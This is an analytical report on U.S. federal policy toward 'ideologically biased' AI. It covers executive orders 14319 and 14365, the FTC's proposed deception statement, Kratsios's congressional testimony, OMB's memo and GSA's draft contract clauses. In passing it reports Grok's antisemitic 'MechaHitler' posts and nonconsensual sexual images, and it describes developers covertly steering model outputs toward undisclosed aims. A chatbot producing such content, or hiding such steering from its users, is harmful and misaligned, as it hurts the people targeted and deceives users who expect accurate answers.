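AI companies said little in the first days. OpenAI told the AP it was waiting for detailed guidance but believed its work on objectivity already made ChatGPT consistent with the order. If so, OpenAI had no reason to change anything. But it was referring to its public product and did not mention a special edition for agencies. A company that expects to use one standard of objectivity in both markets has more to lose in the public market if officials later interpret "neutral" more strictly.

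Microsoft declined to comment. Musk's company xAI pointed to an earlier comment that called Trump's AI announcements a "positive step" but did not answer a question about the effect on its chatbot Grok. Anthropic, Google, Meta and Palantir did not immediately respond. Their silence is weak evidence either way, because a company that planned to adjust its public model for political reasons would gain little by announcing it.

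If companies had not deliberately built ideology into their models, the order should have changed few of them. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and Trump adviser, believed they had, and said of Google's false pictures, "It's 100% intentional." AI scholars told Michigan Public there was no proof that anyone had designed a major chatbot to give liberal answers and censor conservative views. If the scholars are right, the order's ban on judgments that developers "intentionally encode" applies to little in existing models, and the main risk is that companies will change their public models based on guesses about what officials will dislike.

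Any later change in a chatbot is also hard to trace to the order. xAI updated Grok twice in July 2025 before Trump signed it. The first update added an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic comments, and xAI apologized and updated it again. Companies also faced other pressure. The Spokesman-Review reported that House Republicans had subpoenaed AI developers in March over possible collusion with the Biden administration to suppress right-wing speech. In July, Missouri's attorney general began investigating whether Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had trained their systems to give biased answers about Trump. If Sacks was right that woke AI was already fading, some companies would have moved in the direction he wanted without any order.

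### The December 2025 order and the FTC

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which aims to stop states from regulating AI in ways the administration considers burdensome. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives Sacks a role in nearly every step, from advising on which state laws to challenge in court to proposing legislation with Kratsios.

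The December order does address the truthfulness of private models, including those the government doesn't buy. Its purpose section says state laws require companies to "embed ideological bias within models". It cites a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which it says "may even force AI models to produce false results". Under Section 4, the Commerce Department must identify state laws that require models "to alter their truthful outputs".

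Sacks could reasonably present most of the December order as a defence of private companies, since they have more freedom when states do not dictate what their models produce. The order also distinguishes between states as buyers and states as regulators, because its proposal for Congress must not override lawful state rules on how states buy AI.

Section 7 is harder to reconcile with what Sacks told Friedberg. It directs the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, to consult Sacks and issue a policy statement on how the ban on unfair and deceptive practices applies to AI models. That ban covers companies whether or not they sell to the government. On July 1, 2026, the FTC (2026) proposed such a statement by a 2–0 vote, warning that AI companies that distort their systems' outputs for "undisclosed ideological objectives" could be deceiving consumers.

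Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains the FTC's view that customers expect accuracy because companies market AI as a tool that gives the best answer available. In a passage quoted by TechFreedom (2026), the FTC wrote that truth and accuracy are often "implicit objectives in requests to AI systems". A company that secretly steered its system toward another goal would therefore break a promise to its customers. The FTC's examples include building "equity" goals into a system and avoiding politically sensitive topics without telling users. The rule would apply whatever the company's reasons, but it wouldn't cover ordinary mistakes. Rozen and Godoy (2026), in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, reported that even training a chatbot to avoid responses that discriminate against particular groups could break the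 law.

Before the FTC published its proposal, Colorado repealed the rules that Trump had complained about (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). The FTC also objected to the revised law because it believed companies would still be liable for discriminatory results when customers use their products. Its theory also applies where no state law is involved, such as when a company steers its model because of its employees' politics or public pressure.

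The proposal borrows language from the July order. Spencer Fane quotes the FTC on companies that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas" and attributes the phrase to "the EO on AI". The phrase comes from the purpose section of Order 14319, where it describes models that the government must not procure, and it does not appear in the December order. The FTC applied it to products that private companies sell to consumers.

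The FTC's statement does not turn the July order into a regulation. It relies on a different law and was still a proposal when the comment period closed on July 31, 2026. It would also allow the biased product that Sacks said the government would tolerate, if the company disclosed the bias clearly and prominently. That disclosure rule addresses Sacks's complaint on the podcast that users would not know when a model was misleading them. But it would regulate private models, and in one respect it is stricter than the July order. A vendor can meet the order's transparency requirement by giving documents to an agency, whereas a notice in the terms of service would not be enough under the FTC's proposal.

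Kit Walsh of EFF had accepted that the government may choose services for its own use, but EFF opposed the proposal. In joint comments, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) argued that it invites improper pressure on AI developers. If the FTC adopts the proposal, a separate government model may no longer be enough for the invented company with the job advertisements. That model would satisfy the agency buying it, but the company would still have to warn the bakery owner about the extra sentence or train the public model to leave it out.

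## Michael Kratsios's testimony and the rules that followed

Michael Kratsios, the OSTP director, told senators in September 2025 that the order gave the government "a lot of leverage" over the companies that build AI models. Like Sacks, he presented it as a purchasing rule but hoped it would change more than the government's own software. He emphasized the penalties for vendors that broke the rule. Over the following months, OMB and GSA worked out how agencies could impose them.

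Kratsios joined the first Trump administration in 2017, became chief technology officer in 2019, and was later a managing director at Scale AI, a data company (Hendrix, 2025, *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director Michael Kratsios Testifies*). In January 2025 Trump directed him, Sacks and the national security adviser to write the AI Action Plan.

Kratsios discussed the AI Action Plan a week after its release at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The transcript, *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (CSIS, 2025), covers chip exports, data centers and state laws. Neither Kratsios nor his interviewer discussed the order on woke AI or its effect on private models. Kratsios said that AI rules should come from regulators who know a particular industry, such as the Food and Drug Administration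 for medical tools. That view is consistent with an order that covers only purchases, but he did not connect the two.

### "Move the companies in a direction"

In his opening statement at a hearing on September 10, 2025, Kratsios said that the order "incentivizes removing ideological hindrances to innovation and model accuracy", without limiting the incentive to models that agencies buy (Senate Commerce Committee, *AI've Got a Plan*, official hearing record, 2026).

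Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, then complained about ChatGPT's answers to questions his staff had just asked it. Told to answer only yes or no, it had answered that God is not real, that COVID-19 was not made in a lab, and that children should receive gender-affirming care. This was a poor test of truth-seeking, because under the order, models should acknowledge uncertainty, and the staff's instructions prevented that. Schmitt asked whether the government was considering disclosure requirements, audit standards "or something".

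Kratsios answered that the executive branch's power lay in "the way that the Federal Government procures technology". He said OMB was writing guidance, and that companies selling the government a model that was not truth-seeking and accurate would face "pretty harsh" repercussions. He called the order a tool to "move the companies in a direction toward truth seeking and accurate models". In his view, the government had leverage because most developers were "beyond excited" to supply it. He said the order, combined with the plan's support for open-source models, could help bring accurate and truth-seeking models "to the American people".

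Schmitt complained about a public chatbot, and Kratsios offered the order as the remedy. The order could solve Schmitt's problem only if OpenAI changed the version everyone uses, since a separate model for agencies would leave his staff with the same answers. Sacks said the order "discourages" companies from building DEI into models, but Kratsios more clearly expressed a hope that it would also change products for the public. His testimony was still consistent with the legal claim that the order covers only federal purchases, because he named purchasing as the power available and did not claim any authority to order changes in private models. But he did not tell the senators that a company remained free to sell a biased product to the public, as Sacks had told his podcast co-host.

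### The senators' questions about Grok

Three Democrats asked whether the administration would apply the order to xAI's Grok, whose offensive posts that summer had been antisemitic rather than "woke". Gary Peters of Michigan said that agencies including the Pentagon had reportedly bought Grok anyway. Kratsios replied that the administration took accuracy seriously "no matter what type of bias" a model had. When Peters asked whether racist content was acceptable because it was not woke, Kratsios began an answer about "any type of bias in models", but Peters interrupted him.

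Senator Jacky Rosen of Nevada cited a *Wired* report that the White House had pressed GSA to approve Grok. She asked Kratsios to commit to keeping AI that promotes antisemitic conspiracy theories out of federal agencies. He committed to carrying out the president's order. When Rosen said that this was not an answer, Kratsios responded that her examples "obviously" were not truth-seeking and accurate, and that the order was meant to help avoid such behavior. Rosen's office described the exchange as a refusal in a press release, *During Rosen Questioning, Trump Administration Refuses to Directly Commit to Not*. Kratsios had agreed that such content would fail the order's standard, but he had promised nothing about Grok.

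Ed Markey of Massachusetts, who called the policy "extortion", asked whether a model would break the rule if it stated that its developer had intentionally trained it to adopt a political viewpoint. Kratsios said it would if it "wasn't true seeking or accurate". Markey then read a Grok post claiming that xAI had tried to train it "to appeal to the right", and asked whether the government should disqualify the company. Kratsios began with "Yes", but then said only that the restrictions would apply to models that failed the standard in OMB's unfinished guidance. Markey treated the post as an admission, though a chatbot's account of its own training is weak evidence of what its developer did.

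In his answer to Markey, Kratsios left out half of the order, the neutrality principle, which forbids developers to intentionally encode partisan judgments even if the resulting answers are accurate. In his replies about Grok, he spoke of truth-seeking and accuracy but did not mention neutrality.

Kratsios also accepted the senators' examples, which came from the public version of Grok, as examples of what the order was meant to prevent. Under a strict reading of the procurement-only claim, he could have answered that only the version sold to agencies matters. Accepting the examples is reasonable if both versions share a model. But if officials judge a vendor partly by what its public chatbot does, the vendor has a reason to change that chatbot.

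Kratsios was relying on the order's contract terms to settle such disputes. Later in the same hearing, John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked how advanced the testing of AI models was. "Certainly not advanced enough," Kratsios said, adding that even the understanding of how to evaluate models was incomplete. If an agency cannot reliably measure truthfulness, it will find it hard to prove that a vendor has broken the contract's truthfulness terms.

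### OMB's memorandum of December 2025

On December 11, 2025, three weeks after the order's 120-day deadline, OMB issued its guidance as memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. In it, OMB director Vought (2025) told agencies to include terms on the principles in every new solicitation or order for an LLM.

Agencies must request at least four things from vendors:

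- an acceptable use policy, which sets out appropriate and inappropriate uses of the product;
- a model, system or data card, a document that typically summarizes a model's training, risks and test scores;
- tutorials or other guides for users;
- a way for users to send the vendor feedback about outputs that violate the principles, for which a general inbox is enough.

None of this is burdensome, since developers commonly prepare such material for commercial customers. An agency that wants more assurance may ask for system prompts, information about training that affects factual accuracy, a description of what the content filters block, and the results of the vendor's own bias tests. In one such test, the vendor gives a model paired prompts on political topics and compares the answers. The agency may also ask whether the vendor changed the model to comply with the rules of any government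 other than the U.S. federal government, such as the European Union or a U.S. state.

System prompts are therefore an optional request, although Rozenshtein had expected their disclosure to settle whether a company was neutral. The memo also restates the neutrality principle without the order's phrase "such as DEI" and never mentions DEI. This makes the guidance look more even-handed than the order, but the memo cannot change the order's text.

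OMB was less strict about existing contracts. Agencies "should" add the new terms "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before using an option to extend a contract. They had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing procedures and give their staff a way to report outputs that violate the principles. The memo expires after two years unless OMB decides otherwise.

Vought told agencies to label the relevant requirements "material to eligibility and payment". This supports ending a contract for default when a vendor "refuses to take corrective action", so a vendor that fixes the problem should be able to keep its contract. The label might matter more for a vendor that lies, because the False Claims Act lets the government recover triple damages for knowingly false claims that are material to payment.

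### Does the memo reach beyond purchased models?

The memo supports the procurement-only claim more explicitly than the order does. Its requirements cover "any LLM procured by an agency", and it does not govern regulatory actions about "non-agency uses of AI". It also leaves out AI that a contractor uses for administrative work. An engineering firm that chooses to draft its reports with a chatbot therefore has nothing to disclose, although some people had described the policy more broadly in July. But leaving regulation out of a purchasing memo does not prevent the government from regulating AI in other ways, as the FTC's later proposal showed.

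OMB extended the guidance beyond purchased LLMs in two ways, both concerning the government's own tools. Agencies must use it, where practicable, when they buy image or voice generators, which partly addresses the order's omission of images. They are also expected to document how the models they build meet the principles. Models under a free open-source license are exempt, though agencies should check them before use.

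The memo's requests about training come closest to covering public products. A company usually does much of this work before it adapts a model for a particular customer, so its answers may also describe the public product. However, the memo only lets agencies ask about this work and does not tell companies to change it. Agencies may also ask about "customizable system instructions," which could let them adjust a model's behavior for their own staff without changing the public version.

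The rules are still weak when an agency buys through a reseller. Vought acknowledged that the information available in these cases depends on whether the developer is willing to cooperate. A developer with no federal contract can refuse, and the agency must then decide whether it knows enough to buy.

### Kratsios's answers to the House

A month after the memo, Kratsios testified before a House subcommittee. In the exchanges that Lima-Strong (2026) published in *Transcript*, Kratsios never said whether Order 14319 would affect private models, but he defended the plan's proposed changes to NIST's risk framework as an effort to "depoliticize NIST".

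Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, asked Kratsios about the December order's objection to state laws that alter models' "truthful outputs". She asked what a truthful output was and on what legal basis the administration would decide. He referred her to OMB's memo three times. The memo restates the truth-seeking principle but gives no method for deciding what is true, and it excludes private uses of AI. So he answered a question about private models by citing guidance for federal buyers. This looks more like unfamiliarity than a change of policy, since he said he did not know the memo's details or work on procurement guidance.

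Zoe Lofgren of California brought up Grok again, saying that it had recently produced thousands of sexual images of people without their consent, including images of children. She asked whether GSA's September deal with xAI was still active. Kratsios said that he was not involved in GSA's purchasing and that agencies should remove employees who misused AI. Neither of the Unbiased AI Principles deals with such images, so the exchange was not a clear test of the order.

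Laura Friedman, also of California, read out posts from July 2025 in which Grok had praised Hitler, and said that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had just announced that the department would use Grok on all of its classified and unclassified networks. Friedman accepted that Musk had "every right" to put his ideology into the AI on his own platform. She objected only to the government paying for it, the same distinction Sacks had drawn.

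Kratsios replied that agencies looking to buy LLMs "need to conform with that policy", meaning OMB's. That was too broad, because the memo does not apply to national security systems, a category that includes classified networks, and only encourages agencies to follow it there. GSA's deal with xAI also predated the memo, so the weaker terms for existing contracts would apply. In September Kratsios had stressed the penalties for vendors, but when Friedman asked about a particular vendor and sought a commitment to end partnerships with companies that "flagrantly violate basic decency", he again said that employees who misuse AI should be held accountable.

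### GSA's draft contract clause

GSA released a draft of the contract language that Sacks had expected on March 6, 2026, five days before the agencies' deadline. According to the law firm Venable's summary, *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026), GSA intended to add the clause to all new and existing Multiple Award Schedule contracts, which are long-term agreements that let agencies order commercial products on terms GSA has already negotiated. The clause would have covered many of the existing contracts that OMB had treated leniently.

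The draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered AI systems generally, not only LLMs. Contractors had to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that a system "is developed and monitored" in line with the principles. GSA restored the reference to diversity, equity and inclusion in the neutrality principle. It also made contractors, including resellers, responsible for the compliance of any company whose AI they supplied.

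The government could test a system at any time for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", using benchmarks that it did not have to disclose. It could suspend the system until the contractor fixed any problem. If an agency ended the contract for breach of the principles, the contractor would owe "reasonable decommissioning costs". Agencies and vendors could negotiate changes to several parts of the clause when placing an order, but not to this part.

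GSA limited the tests to the system "as deployed and configured for government users". A company could pass with a special government version, regardless of how its public chatbot responded. The draft also gave the government exclusive use of any version customized under the contract, and barred companies from using government data, including the secret benchmarks, to improve products for other customers. These terms would prevent a company from building a model for an agency and then selling it to everyone, which is the most direct kind of spillover.

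They could also encourage a less direct kind. A company that cannot reuse its government model has to recover the model's whole cost from federal sales. Retraining the model that all its customers share may be cheaper, and the draft allowed this if the company did the work independently and without the government's confidential information.

Government testing would partly answer Merve Hickok's criticism, on the legal site Lawfare, that OMB's memo let vendors evaluate themselves and subjected existing contracts to weak scrutiny (Hickok, 2026). She is right on both points. The bias tests listed in the memo are the vendor's own, an agency need not request them, and an existing contract may run unchanged until its next extension. A vendor that does badly on its own tests has little reason to design harder ones. Kratsios's assurance that buyers must conform with OMB's policy does not answer this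 objection, because an agency can conform by collecting the vendor's documents.

GSA published a revised clause on June 17, 2026. Its new title refers to safeguarding data within LLMs (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). According to PubKGroup, a publisher of government contracting news, the clause applies when an LLM processes government data, with exceptions for LLMs embedded in commercial products and for incidental uses.

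The revision also eased the terms for vendors. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), it capped decommissioning costs and required the government to give written notice and a chance to fix a fault before ending a contract for cause. In the March draft, contractors owed decommissioning costs only for breaching the Unbiased AI Principles, so the cap suggests that the principles survived in some form. The cap also makes Kratsios's description of the repercussions as "pretty harsh" less accurate, since the order had set no limit on those costs.

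The clause was still a proposal in the summer of 2026. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group, filed comments on July 23, and ACT's *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026) followed on August 3. GSA was still consulting companies on its standard terms more than a year after Trump signed the order. But agencies did not have to wait for GSA, because OMB had already told them to include terms on the principles in their own contracts.

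The government did cut off a leading AI company in early 2026, but for a different reason. Burr & Forman, another law firm, reported in *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* that all federal agencies had been ordered to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute with the Defense Department. The department had reportedly demanded to use Anthropic's model for "all lawful purposes". GSA's March draft similarly demanded a license for "any lawful Government purpose", but Crowell & Moring said the June version pulled this back.

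The Anthropic dispute was about how the government could use a model, not about ideological bias, so it is not an example of the order's enforcement. But it may affect how vendors judge the risk of displeasing officials, because Anthropic lost its users in every federal agency, while Order 14319 provides for an agency to end a contract over the model it bought, after the vendor has had time to fix it.
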